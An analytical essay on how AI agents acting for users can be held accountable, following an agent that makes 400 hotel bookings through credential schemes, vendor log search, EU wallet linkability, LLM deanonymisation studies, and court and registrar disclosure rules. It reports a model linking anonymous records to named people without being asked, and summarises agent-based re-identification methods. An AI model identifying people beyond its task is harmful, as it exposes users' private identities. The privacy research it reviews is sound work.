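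Their other main claim is that evasion makes an agent worse at its job. In one test, the hacking agent's success rate fell from 51% to 9% when its operator evaded the search. The evidence from the trait tests is less clear, because even with nobody evading, the success rate varied between 21% and 50% depending on how many traits the pages contained. Differences of that size may therefore be chance.

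Search time depends on how many sessions were active in the time window, not on the size of the whole log. In tests with 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, the time to search for exact strings rose in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the text as tokens, the short chunks that models process, was about twice as fast as searching letter by letter. A large vendor might have millions of sessions running at once, far more than these tests covered. The experiments also used only a few model families and did not fully test the case where investigators have to guess where an agent will go next and put markers there in advance.

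### What a match leads to

A match leads to an account, which belongs to the travel company if the company runs the agent, or to the user if the user runs it at home.

A match is also weaker evidence than a signature, because it shows only that a session contained the marked text, not that the session made the reservations. If a hotel employee pasted the booking references into a chatbot to draft a complaint, that session would match too, unless it fell outside the time window.

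The method cannot trace agents whose operators run the model on their own hardware, because no vendor has logs of them. Chocron and colleagues argue that this limitation matters less than it seems, since even sophisticated attackers have relied on hosted models. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 targets. The method can also trace agents that use hosted copies of open models, if the hosting company keeps logs and agrees to search them.

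Chocron and colleagues stress that nobody has to register in advance or identify themselves continuously. That is true, but the vendor becomes a linking party, whether or not it is fit to be one. Its linking record is also unusually revealing because it combines a name with the user's instructions and much of what the agent read, whereas the issuer in the two-layer scheme holds only a name and a public value. If the vendor deletes its logs quickly to protect users, the hotel may complain too late for the vendor to trace the user.

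### The 400 reservations under each approach

The table assumes that the hotel wants to allow each user at most 20 reservations.

| | Signed company | Anonymous credential | Log search | Two-layer scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the hotel sees at booking | The company's domain | Proof that an approved agent is within its limit | Nothing extra | 7731 and a sealed identity |
| How many of the 400 succeed | As many as the company's shared limit allows | 20 for each credential | All 400 | 20 |
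| Can the hotel keep the offender out? | Only with the whole company, unless requests carry a customer number | No, though PACT can reduce or end access | Only if the vendor suspends the account | Yes, by blocking 7731 |
| Whom can the hotel bill? | The company | Nobody, unless it took a deposit | Whoever the vendor or a court names | Whoever the linking party names |
| Who can connect the booking to the user? | The company | Nobody, using the credential | The vendor, if the user has the account | The linking party and the issuer together |
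| Does it work if the operator won't take part? | No | No | Yes, if a participating vendor hosts the model | No |

When a travel company runs the agent, signing is probably the best choice. The hotel has a named company to bill, and if each customer has a separate number, it can block an offender without blocking the company's other customers. An independent linking party would add little except in a dispute over who was at fault.

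For a user who runs the agent at home, the choice is between an anonymous credential and the two-layer scheme. Both require someone to approve the user in advance, and both can stop the agent at 20 reservations. If the agent abuses the service, a hotel that accepted an anonymous credential can keep any deposit but do nothing more, and nobody can force the attester to reveal a link it doesn't have. The two-layer scheme lets the hotel keep the offender out and, if the loss is serious, find out who it was, but every honest user has to accept that someone could identify them. That risk seems hard to justify for searching room prices and more reasonable for holding 20 rooms, so a hotel might ask for an anonymous credential at the search page and a sealed identity only at the booking page.

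However, an anonymous credential may give the user less protection than it appears to. If the agent uses a hosted model, the vendor's log may contain the hotel's booking references under the user's own account. The hotel can't trace the credential, but a court could order the vendor to search for the references. Users are untraceable by both routes only if they also run the model themselves. Of the four approaches, only the two-layer scheme can identify someone who does that without exposing them to the hotel from the start, and only if the hotel refuses agents without a credential.

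## Whether identifiers and behaviour give the user away

Even if nobody opens the linking record, the hotel may be able to work out who is behind agent 7731. The agent may have shown the same number to an airline that knows the user's name. Its credential may carry a signature that other sites can recognise. The booking details may also be enough to find the user with a web search.

### One number on every service

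Suppose the agent uses the number 7731 with every company. The hotel has the dates and the room type, a pharmacy has a delivery address and a list of medicines, and an airline has the name on the passport. If the three companies match their logs by agent number, they can link the hotel's nameless record to a person's name, address and illness. Palakodety calls identifiers reused like this, such as American Social Security numbers, "universal join keys".

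The risk grows with every service that knows the user's name. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 services know it and each has a 5% chance of selling, sharing or losing its records. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and whoever gets those records can use the agent's number to identify the user in the hotel's log. If the agent had used a different number at each service, the number would not link any of those records to the hotel's log.

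A leak can also expose what the user does afterwards. Palakodety therefore asks for "forward unlinkability", meaning that nobody can use a leaked identifier to follow the user's later activity. An agent that keeps the same identifier, such as 7731, for years doesn't give its user this protection.

### Signatures that stay the same

Separate numbers achieve little if the credential sent with them is recognisable. An ordinary credential includes the issuer's signature, a long number unique to that credential. The hotel needs the signature to check the credential, so the user's software sends the same one on every visit to every site. A hotel that knows the agent as 7731 and an airline that knows it as 2094 can therefore link the two by comparing signatures. Leaving out the user's name doesn't help, because the signature stays the same whichever details the user reveals.

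The issuer can learn more than the hotel and the airline can, because it made the signature and can store a copy with the user's name. If the hotel sends the signature to the issuer, the issuer can look up the user. The issuer then acts as a second linking party, without the conditions that bind the official one.

This is the main privacy objection to the EU's digital identity wallet. Under Article 5a(16) of the eIDAS Regulation, the EU's law on electronic identity, the wallet's technical framework must not allow issuers to obtain data with which they could track, link or correlate what users do, and it must enable techniques that ensure unlinkability (quoted in Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026, *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*). Yet current wallet proposals use classic signature schemes such as ECDSA (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026, *SoK*). These schemes produce recognisable signatures.

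The usual fix is batch issuance, in which the issuer gives the wallet, say, 50 copies of the credential, each with a different signature, and the wallet uses each copy once. The hotel and the airline can no longer match signatures, but the issuer can still keep a list of all 50. Flamini and colleagues call the method costly and note that it fails if the issuer and a service collude. A busy agent would also have to keep returning for more copies, which would show the issuer how active it was.

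In slides for a 2025 conference of the IACR, an international association for cryptology research, cryptographers concluded that the design did not satisfy the legal requirement of unlinkability, because classic signatures cannot prevent an issuer and a service from working together to link a user. A defender of the wallet could reply that the issuer learns nothing unless a service passes the signature on. The cryptographers' reading seems closer to the legal text, which concerns what the technical framework allows, not what issuers and services promise.

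Official responses have so far done little to change the formats. In December 2025 the EDPS's *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025) presented anonymous credentials as the remedy for linkability and noted that few systems had adopted them. Digital rights groups raised wider concerns about the wallet's draft rules in epicenter.works' *Open letter concerning the fourth batch of eIDAS Implementing Acts* (2026). The European Commission's *Reply to the open letter of 10 March 2026* (2026) states that Article 5a(16) binds the whole technical framework and that the drafts "maintain this standard in full", but it doesn't discuss signatures or batch issuance.

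Flamini and colleagues attribute the delay mostly to security rules. Designers concentrated on the national identity card, which may use only approved cryptographic methods, and these don't include zero-knowledge proofs. The secure chips that stop people from copying credentials don't support such proofs either. Researchers have now found ways around this limitation. A proof that works with existing chips takes roughly 350 milliseconds, compared with 10 for a design with more suitable chips. The IETF is standardising the basic cryptography, and ETSI, a European standards body, is writing a standard for the wallet.

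Those standards may arrive after the wallets do. Member states must offer wallets by the end of 2026, but early that year the EU's cybersecurity agency found none deployed or certified, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. The wallet's technical blueprint has since reached version 3.0. Further updates are expected to be small, according to Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0*, but a new signature scheme would be a large change.

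An agent scheme can avoid the problem even if it relies on the wallet to check identities. The user would show the wallet once, to the issuer of the agent's credential. After that, the agent would prove to each hotel that it has a valid signature without revealing the signature, as in the two-layer scheme. The leak returns if the agent presents the wallet credential or uses the same public key everywhere, since the key is then as recognisable as 7731.

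### What the request contains

Even if an agent's identifiers and signatures reveal nothing about its user, the agent still has to tell a hotel what the user wants. He et al. concede that when an agent books one household's appointments, the content of those bookings reveals its owner, and that no identity architecture can prevent this. Together, a dentist appointment for two children, a boiler repair at a street address and a hotel room with a cot could easily describe only one family in a town.

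A delivery address is the simplest case. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested how well addresses identify people. They recruited 43 people in Switzerland who agreed to share their home and work addresses, then generated three weeks of artificial phone-location data around those places. An AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out the addresses from the data and checked the home address in a public register of buildings. It then searched directories, company websites and social media for a matching person.

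The agent gave a name for 19 of the 43 people, and 18 of those names were correct (94.7% precision, 41.9% recall). Each attempt took 17 minutes on average and cost $2.24. The sample was small and not random, and nearly half the participants appeared in a public residential register. Large apartment blocks could stop the search because too many people share the address. A pharmacy that delivers to the user's home already has the exact address, so it could skip the first step, but it may not know where the user works.

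Websites can recognise people by how they type and move a mouse. Kang and colleagues found that when an agent does both, the typing and mouse movements identify the software instead of the user. The user's choice of hotels, dates and rooms is still visible to the website.

### Naming people from posts, searches and interviews

Researchers have long known how to match nameless records to people, but it used to take a skilled analyst. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do it cheaply. The study took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search was given only a summary of each person's posts. It identified 226 of them correctly and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per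 attempt.

Another experiment tested matching without open web search. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles, models had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. One model summarised the posts, a similarity search picked 100 candidates, and other models chose the best match or declined to answer. At 99% precision, this method found 45.1% of the accounts, while an older method without language models found 0.1%.

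Results were much weaker when people had revealed less. Lermen and colleagues split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between a general film forum and more specialised ones, then tried to match the halves using only opinions about films. At 99% precision, they matched 2.8% of users. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

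Search histories resemble an agent's activity more closely than forum posts do. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used search logs that AOL released in 2006. They removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, then selected 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. For 10 of these, a Gemini agent with web access produced a name that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The researchers chose the 40 histories because they looked promising, so the one-in-four rate doesn't apply to search histories in general.

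Ko and colleagues also found that a model may identify someone without being asked to. In a test with invented records, Claude 4.5 was given an ordinary analysis task and linked a nameless record to a named one in 16 of 20 cases. A hotel employee who asks a model to look for fraud in the agent logs, and gives it the guest list too, might therefore also get the names of the agents' users.

Newer models did well at identifying people from interviews. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used public facts about real people to generate 822 artificial interviews about work, then removed the names. The best five of the 15 model set-ups they tested identified 47–48% of the people. For six set-ups, precision rose to 89–97% when Wen and Li counted only answers in which the model expressed high confidence. An attacker can therefore discard most wrong answers without knowing the right ones.

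| Experiment | Material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, web search | 338 forum users | 67% | 90% |
| Lermen and colleagues, account matching | 987 people, 89,000 accounts | 45.1% | 99% |
| Lermen and colleagues, film opinions | 9,781 Reddit users | 2.8% | 99% |
| Thees and colleagues | 43 location records | 41.9% | 94.7% |
| Ko and colleagues, AOL | 40 selected search histories | 10 confirmed names | Not measured |
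| Wen and Li | 822 artificial interviews | 47–48% for the five best set-ups | 89–97% for confident answers from six set-ups |

### Profiling users from agent traffic

Two other experiments used real agents, but the observer watched network traffic instead of running a website. Encryption hid the content of the messages, but the observer could still see their size, timing and sometimes their destination.

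Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic between users and 50 agents. Their classifier identified the agent in use with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.866. They then used the mix of agents each user used to guess which of 12 occupational groups the user belonged to. The correct group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time for 3,306 simulated users and 69.1% of the time for 49 real people, compared with 25% for random guessing.

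Research agents reveal more because they visit so many sites. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025), an agent visited 70–140 web domains to answer a single question. A model given only the domains and timings reconstructed much of what the user had asked. It also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits with high accuracy from a simulated week of browsing. The users were invented personas, and the trait test included only 35 of them. Jeong and colleagues measured how similar the model's answers were to the true ones, so their results can't be compared with the other experiments on precision or recall.

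The hotel can't carry out either attack alone, because it sees only the agent's visits to its own site. But if many services pool their logs under one agent number, they get something close to what Jeong's network observer had, plus the contents of the requests.

### How far the results apply to agents

None of these experiments used the records that a service keeps on visiting agents, so any figure for the hotel would be a guess. The film results suggest that one booking with no name or address would rarely identify anyone, and that the risk rises as the history under 7731 grows. Forum users write about their jobs, towns and hobbies for years, while a booking form has only a few fields, so the forum results apply more directly to agents that post or send messages for their users.

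Most of the samples also make identification look easier than it is. The forum users Lermen and colleagues studied had published their real names, and Wen and Li studied people who had introduced themselves on Reddit with links to their own web pages. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall may be lower for typical users, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should also apply to them.

Even if it does, precision could fall sharply. In the web-search test, the agent named the wrong person for about 7.4% of profiles. Suppose a hotel has 1,000 users, and only 100 are as easy to find as the people in that test, while the rest can't be found. At the test's rates, the agent would correctly name about 67 users and give the wrong name for about 74. More than half its answers would be wrong, and a hotel that acted on them would accuse many people who had never sent an agent.

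This is a reason to distrust such searches as evidence, but it does little to protect users who are easy to find. A persistent pseudonym probably protects someone who books one room a year and has no public profile, but it gives much less protection to a self-employed consultant whose agent books travel to every conference listed on the consultant's website.

### What each remedy costs the hotel

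The least disruptive fix is to give the agent a separate number for each service, as in the two-layer scheme. The hotel then can't warn other hotels about 7731 or learn from them that the agent caused trouble elsewhere, but it loses nothing else.

Changing the number more often also protects users from the hotel's own log, but after each change the hotel can't link new visits to earlier ones. In the terms of *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, visits without a consistent identifier are anonymous rather than pseudonymous.

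| How long the number lasts | Records that it connects | How long a ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| For good, on every service | Everything the agent does | For good, and other services can join in |
| For good, on one service | All visits to that service | For good, on that service |
| One week, on one service | One week of visits | Until the week ends |
| One booking | That booking and its cancellation | The agent can return at once |

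Suppose the hotel allows 20 reservations per number. If the number changes weekly, someone who wants to make 400 fake reservations needs 20 weeks. If it changes with every booking, the limit has no effect unless the credential itself counts uses, as anonymous rate-limited credentials do.

Changing numbers also hurts honest users, because an agent with a new number can't show three years of completed stays. The hotel has to treat every agent as a newcomer and might ask them all for the same deposit. It could give good customers a signed statement that they have completed ten stays, and they could later prove this without revealing the old number. Nobody would volunteer a statement about 400 cancellations, though, so a change of number would still erase a bad reputation.

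A ban can outlast the number if the issuer withdraws the credential behind it, which He and colleagues call a partial repair. The hotel could block 7731 by itself in seconds, but it would have to persuade the issuer to withdraw the credential.

Changing identifiers doesn't remove revealing details from the content of requests, so the agent also has to send less information. It can leave the reason for a trip out of a hotel search, or have a parcel delivered to a collection point instead of the user's home. Deleting names alone is much less effective. When Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in interviews that models had previously identified, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the interviews. Replacing identifying details with false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but an agent can't falsify details that the request depends on, such as a user's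 need for a step-free room.

Jeong and colleagues tried hiding real activity among decoys and sending agents to fewer, more general sites, which made their attacks 29% less effective on average. A hotel might tolerate decoy searches, but decoy reservations would recreate the original problem.

A hotel that asks agents for less proof to search than to book could also accept shorter-lived identifiers for searches. An agent would search prices under a new identifier each time and make reservations under a lasting one that works only at that hotel.

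## Who may have the link opened, and what a harmed party gets

Suppose the hotel took no deposit, nothing in the 400 bookings identifies anyone, and the hotel wants to be paid for its empty rooms. It now has to ask the linking party to open the link between 7731 and the user, and the rules for opening links determine how useful its signed logs and sealed values are. If the linking party opens links only for police investigating serious crimes, the hotel is no more likely to recover its money than if 7731 had been an unlinked number. If anyone with a complaint can get a name, the user has little more privacy than a passport scan would have given them.

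### What the rules have to settle

| Choice | Protects the user most | Helps the hotel most |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | A court or the police | Any service with a complaint |
| For what harm | Serious crime | Any breach of the service's terms |
| On what proof | Signed requests and evidence of loss, tested by a judge | The service's own account |
| With what notice to the user | Before the opening, with time to object | None |
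| With what record | A log that outsiders can audit, and published totals | Makes little difference |

A scheme can be lenient on one row if it is strict on another. For example, letting any hotel apply does less harm if a judge examines the proof.

Early notice probably does less harm here than in most investigations, where warning a suspect usually gives them a chance to destroy evidence. The hotel already holds the signed requests, and the user can't alter them. Notice also lets a user whose agent was hijacked explain this before the hotel gets their name. A fraudster could use the time to move money, so a judge might need the power to delay notice. Under China's system, a person gets no notice when a court or law-enforcement body traces them in a legal proceeding.

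### Court orders in England and the United States

In England, a victim can ask a civil court to make a third party name a wrongdoer. The order takes its name from *Norwich Pharmacal*, a 1973 case in which the House of Lords made the customs authorities name importers who had infringed a company's patent. The authorities had handled the goods but had done nothing wrong. The victim must show that they have an arguable case that someone wronged them, that they need the information to seek redress, and that the third party was involved in the wrongdoing and can probably identify the wrongdoer. The court then considers whether disclosure is proportionate.

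The wrong does not have to be a crime. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the ticket resale site Viagogo to name people who had sold rugby tickets above face value, in breach of the ticket conditions. A hotel whose terms forbid mass bookings could make a similar argument. The linking party would probably count as mixed up in the wrong, because the hotel relied on that party's promise to open the link when it accepted the agent. If a separate issuer holds the names, the hotel needs an order against the issuer too.

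The English Court of Appeal suggested in *Totalise v Motley Fool* (2001) that a court could, before deciding, have a website tell the user about the application and pass on any objections. A linking party could do the same through the agent. The main obstacle for the hotel is cost, because applicants normally pay the third party's reasonable costs as well as their own and then try to recover both from the wrongdoer. Since 2022, English courts have had a specific power to allow applications against third parties abroad when the victim needs a name for a claim in England, but this does not guarantee that the order can be enforced abroad.

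In the United States, the hotel would sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena the linking party. Courts are cautious when the defendant is an anonymous speaker. Under *Dendrite v. Doe*, a 2001 New Jersey decision that many courts have drawn on, the claimant must try to notify the speaker and must produce evidence for each part of the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously. Cancelling reservations is hardly speech, so a court would probably ask for less. A European hotel planning a lawsuit at home can also ask a US federal court, under section 1782 of the federal judicial code, for evidence from a company in that court's district, which could help if the user's AI lab is in California.

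### Police orders under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Police and prosecutors in the EU can now get data across borders much faster. The e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark, lets a judicial authority in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data. According to Baker McKenzie's *European criminal law enforcement is stepping up* (2026), the provider generally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in urgent cases. An authority can also order it to preserve data for at least 60 days while a production order is prepared. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) notes that the rules apply wherever the provider stores the data, and that fines can reach 2% of its worldwide turnover.

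The regulation makes names easier to get than most other data. Matheson's *Ireland at the centre of the e-Evidence package* explains that an order for subscriber data, such as a customer's name, or for IP addresses wanted only to identify a user, doesn't require an offence with any minimum prison sentence. ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out* adds that a prosecutor can send a demand for subscriber data across a border without prior review by an authority in the second country. The authority that issued the order should normally tell the person identified, although national law may let it delay or withhold notice.

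The hotel can't use any of this itself, because the regulation covers only criminal proceedings. If a carelessly set limit caused the 400 reservations, there may be no crime to investigate. If the user ordered fake bookings to ruin a competitor, the hotel could report it, but the police would decide whether to pursue the case, and they would receive the name. Whether the hotel could then get the name from the case file depends on national law.

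It is also unclear whether the EU e-Evidence Regulation would cover a linking party. CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* lists communications services, domain-name services, and certain online and cloud services that store or process data for users. Clifford Chance's *EU e-Evidence Regulation and Directive* (2026) includes e-commerce platforms. An AI lab with a chat product probably qualifies, but a body that holds an unsealing key might not. According to Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package*, orders reach only data that the provider has already stored. An issuer's register of names is stored data, but unsealing a value that the police supply is a calculation, and the linking party could argue that no such order requires it.

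It may take a while for practice to match the regulation's text. Shortly before the start date, Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching* reported that many of the national laws and authorities the regulation depends on were not yet in place.

### When the holder of the record decides

A company can also disclose a name without an order, if data protection law allows it. The largest body of evidence on this comes from web domains. Anyone could once look up the name and address behind most domains in a public directory called WHOIS. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, registrars (the companies that sell domains) hid most personal details. webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026) describes how police, trademark lawyers and security researchers suddenly lost data they had used routinely. Registrars still have the records, so they are in much the same position as a linking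 party.

In November 2023 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, launched a pilot called the Registration Data Request Service. A requester looks up a domain, explains on a form why they need the data, and attaches any legal documents. ICANN forwards the request to the registrar, which decides whether to disclose the data. CircleID's *ICANN's Registration Data Request Service Requestor Experiences* (2024) explains that the registrar must weigh the request against the registrant's rights under the GDPR and may be liable if it discloses wrongly. A registrar therefore has a clear legal reason to refuse in doubtful cases, and a linking party would have the same reason.

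Users made just over 3,700 requests during the pilot's two years, according to ICANN (2026). Registrars approved 26% and refused 55%. For the rest, they either gave partial approval or replied that the data was already public. Trademark and copyright owners made 32% of the requests, and law enforcement made 16%.

Registrars take part voluntarily, and by the end of the pilot those taking part managed only 46% of the domains within ICANN's remit. GNSO's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025), from the ICANN body that makes policy for domains such as .com, counts 32,690 domain searches by June 2025. In 7,812 of them, about 24%, the registrar wasn't taking part. Another 13,528 were for domains the service doesn't cover, including country-code domains such as .fr. Only 8,056 searches, about a quarter, reached a registrar that would accept a request.

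When registrars did respond, half of all approvals came within two days, though a tenth took 21 days or more. Refusals took a median of four days, and a tenth took at least 54.

Tucows, a large registrar that left the pilot in early 2025, runs its own request system and reports very different results.

| | ICANN's service, November 2023 to November 2025 | Tucows, September to December 2025 | Tucows, January to March 2026 |
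|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Over 3,700 | 116 | 118 |
| Data disclosed | 26% in full | 60% | 80% |
| Refused | 55% | 6% | Not stated |
| Largest group of requesters | Trademark and copyright owners | Law enforcement | Law enforcement |

Tucows' *Tiered Access update* credits better requests, which followed years of teaching people what to include. That is plausible. In the GNSO figures, registrars cited the law in 651 of 1,865 refusals, or about 35%, and almost as many refusals involved an incomplete request or a requester who had stopped replying. The way requests are counted also explains part of the gap. Tucows points out that ICANN's system records misdirected requests as refusals, including those from domain owners just looking for help. The GNSO committee says the totals also include test requests from the launch period.

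Charging for access may also filter out weak requests. Murphy (2025) reports, in *RDRS may not be dead* and earlier posts on a domain industry blog, that Tucows charges at least $3,000 a year for access but can waive the fee for single-use and non-commercial requesters. ICANN's service is free to use, but Murphy estimates that in its first year it cost ICANN $303 per request in running costs alone, or $3,181 per approved request with half the development costs included.

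### What domain names show about redress

A linking party that behaved like the average registrar in ICANN's pilot would refuse the hotel more often than not. If it behaved like Tucows, a hotel with signed requests and a clear account of its losses would have a good chance of getting a name within days or weeks, without going to court. The difference seems to depend at least as much on how the holder handles requests as on the law. A scheme could regulate that handling by publishing a standard form, setting a deadline and requiring reasons for a refusal.

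A scheme for agents can also avoid the gap left by registrars that don't take part. A trademark owner can't choose which registrar a counterfeiter uses, but a hotel can refuse any credential whose linking party hasn't agreed to consider requests to open the link.

Since August 2025, ICANN's policy has set binding requirements for how registrars process disclosure requests, and people can complain to ICANN if a registrar ignores them. ICANN's *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post‑Registration Data Policy* (2026) reports that ICANN received 77 complaints between September 2025 and March 2026, closed 47 as out of scope and opened investigations into 26. In March 2026, ICANN's board declined to adopt 18 recommendations for a permanent system, and Dreyfus' *How will ICANN's Registration Data Request Service (RDRS) reshape access* (2026) reports that the pilot will run until December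 2027.

Even an approved request may reveal only another intermediary. Many domain owners use a proxy service, which registers the domain in its own name and withholds the customer's details. The GNSO committee notes that registrars don't have to disclose those details, and that a requester may simply be told the data is "publicly available", when the public record gives only the proxy's name. Similarly, if opening the link revealed only a travel company's name, the hotel would still have only an intermediary, though it could at least bill the company.

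The domain figures don't measure whether victims got redress. Neither ICANN nor Tucows reports how many of the disclosed names were real, how many requesters went on to sue or recovered any money, or how many disclosures exposed someone innocent. Names disclosed under an agent scheme should be more reliable, because the issuer checks a passport, whereas registrars have often accepted whatever the customer typed.

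ICANN's service doesn't check whether a requester who selects "law enforcement" works for the police, and the GNSO committee wants authentication to start with that group. Of the 496 requests in that category by June 2025, 413 asked the registrar to keep the request confidential. If police can choose whether the user receives notice, they will apparently choose secrecy most of the time, so a scheme that promises notice should require a judge to approve each exception.

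About 85% of the police requests that Tucows receives come from countries where it has no office, and it says it has an even greater duty to protect due process in those cases. A linking party for agents would also receive requests from foreign police, since its users' agents can deal with hotels in any country.

### The dispute over pseudonyms in the EU's wallet

The EU has already argued over whether the authorities should be able to trace every pseudonym to a real person. Its revised eIDAS Regulation, which took effect in May 2024, lets people use pseudonyms from their digital identity wallet wherever the law doesn't require them to identify themselves. But version 1.4 of the wallet's technical blueprint, published that year, would have let law enforcement trace pseudonyms to legal identities. Leisegang reported in *A wallet full of loopholes* that the digital rights group epicenter.works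 called this a backdoor that would expose the person behind every pseudonym to the authorities.

The details were in a draft called the Pseudonym Rule Book, which the European Commission had removed from its public repository. The Commission said it had agreed with member-state experts to develop the document further before publishing it. The news site netzpolitik.org then published the deleted version.

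The draft resembles escrowed linkage with a single holder. A "Pseudonym Issuer" would check the user's identity to the EU's highest assurance level, then supply a different pseudonym for each service. The issuer could have kept a list of which pseudonyms it gave to whom.

The critics were right that such an issuer could identify the person behind any pseudonym the police brought to it. But this draft does not support their further warning that the state could monitor every use of the wallet. The draft required the issuer to be able to supply pseudonyms without knowing where people would use them, so the state would also have needed the services' logs.

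The rules now in force are closer to what the critics wanted. The eIDAS Regulation requires wallets to let users generate pseudonyms and store them, encrypted, on their own devices. The Commission's implementing rules of November 2024 call for a separate pseudonym for each service and rely on WebAuthn, the standard behind passkeys. The user's device creates a new key pair for each site, and the standard does not give any outside body a list linking those keys to names, so police would need other evidence, such as an IP address, to identify the user.

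A hotel that accepted wallet pseudonyms could therefore recognise and block a user but not have them traced. It might also be barred from demanding more, because Article 5b(9) forbids services that rely on the wallet from refusing pseudonyms where the law doesn't require identification. Hotels in many countries must record guests' identities, but only at check-in. If a hotel rejected a wallet pseudonym when the user was booking because it had no linking record, the user could argue that the hotel had broken Article 5b(9). It appears to be unsettled whether demanding a sealed identity counts as refusing a pseudonym, and a European scheme for agents would need an answer before it launched.

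### Whether victims should have to go through the authorities

He and colleagues defend a strict rule: a victim can't find out who is responsible and can only try to trigger a lawful trace. They argue that any route that let victims open a link directly would also work for the people the scheme is meant to keep out, such as a curious website owner or a group of services pooling their records. They accept that this rule puts victims at a disadvantage, and write that a reader who finds the answer insufficient should reject the model.

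A stalker could set up a small booking site, wait for the target's agent to make a reservation, invent a loss and ask for the name. A data broker could do the same in bulk. Signed requests wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would really have made the booking and the site would be lying only about the loss. Someone other than the complainant therefore has to examine the claim.

Victims also bear a cost, mainly those with small claims. Suppose the 400 empty rooms cost the hotel €8,000, and it has a 50% chance of both getting a name and collecting the money. Its claim is worth €4,000 on average, so going to court makes sense only if it costs less than that. Now suppose the agent makes 20 reservations at each of 20 hotels. The total harm is the same, but each hotel's claim is worth €200, and none of them will hire a lawyer. Because the agent has a different pseudonym at each hotel, the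 hotels can't discover that they have the same offender, so they can't split the cost of suing.

He and colleagues are inconsistent about civil claims. They give breach of contract as one reason agents must be traceable, but when they warn that tracing powers tend to spread, they cite civil disputes as an example of where those powers might be used. If a scheme treats a civil claim over hotel rooms as misuse of the tracing power, it mostly promises accountability for crime.

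Their argument is strong against giving the hotel a name on request, but much weaker against letting the hotel complain directly. The linking party could forward a claim to the user and give them, say, 30 days to pay or dispute it, without telling the hotel who the user is. Tucows already handles some requests similarly. When somebody wanted a domain owner's details to make an unsolicited offer, Tucows instead explained how to contact the owner directly. A stalker who used such a procedure would get at most a reply, and a data broker would get nothing worth selling.

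The linking party could also combine losses spread across several services into one claim. If 20 hotels each send it a sealed value, it can unseal them all and see that they contain the same public value, while the name stays with the issuer. It could then take a combined claim of €8,000 to a court or an arbitrator. Even if the complaints turned out to be baseless, the linking party would have learned which of the complaining hotels the same unnamed person had used. This intrudes less than 20 openings, but the scheme should disclose it to users before they sign up.

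The hotel would have no remedy if the user could ignore the forwarded claim without consequences. The scheme could suspend the user's credential until they respond, and let a judge order the link to be opened if they still refuse to pay a claim that the hotel has proved. An honest user with a defence could then contest the claim under a pseudonym, and the hotel would learn the user's name only when it needed the name to enforce a judgment.

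## Whether trust in the linking party carries over to AI agents

A linking party that forwards claims, suspends credentials and waits for a judge is useful only if hotels and users both trust it. The hotel has to believe that there is a real name behind 7731 and that it can get that name once it has proved its case, and the user has to believe that nobody else can get it. Banks already keep records like this about their customers, but the same arrangement may not work for agents.

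### The argument from banks

Written out in full, the assumption has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Services and users already trust banks and trust service providers to link pseudonyms to people.
2. A linking party for AI agents would be the same kind of organisation doing the same job.
3. Services and users can therefore trust it to link agents to their operators.

Pope and Goodell make the benefits of a pseudonymised identity depend on trust in the record-keeper but leave open whether anyone has earned it, so they don't go as far as the first premise. Their bank also has reasons to be careful that come from banking. It must check its customers by law, a regulator can fine it, and it loses its own money if it lends to someone who doesn't exist. A start-up that offers to vouch for agents has none of these reasons unless a law or a contract creates them.

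A linking party for agents would also have a different job from a bank's. A bank identifies its own customers from its own records, usually because an authority has asked. The linking party would have to weigh complaints from strangers against people it has vouched for. Chan and colleagues list four conditions for a service to rely on an agent's ID: nobody has altered the ID, the stated issuer issued it, it belongs to this agent, and the service trusts the issuer. They suggest existing technology for the first three and set the fourth aside.

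"Trust" is too vague to test as it stands, but it breaks down into six conditions:

- **Accurate identity checks:** the name on file belongs to the person who registered, and honest people can register.
- **Secrecy:** nobody gets the link by theft, bribery or carelessness.
- **No stake:** the linking party gains nothing from either outcome of the dispute.
- **Sound decisions:** it opens the link when it should and refuses when it shouldn't.
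- **Continuity:** the record, and someone able to use it, still exist when a claim arrives years later.
- **Reach:** a hotel in one country can get an answer about a user in another.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried something close to escrowed linkage for people posting online. Under a law revised in January 2007, large websites had to verify the identity of anyone who posted on their public boards. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, pointed out when defending the rule that posters didn't have to show readers their real names. Readers could see a pseudonym while the site kept the identity data.

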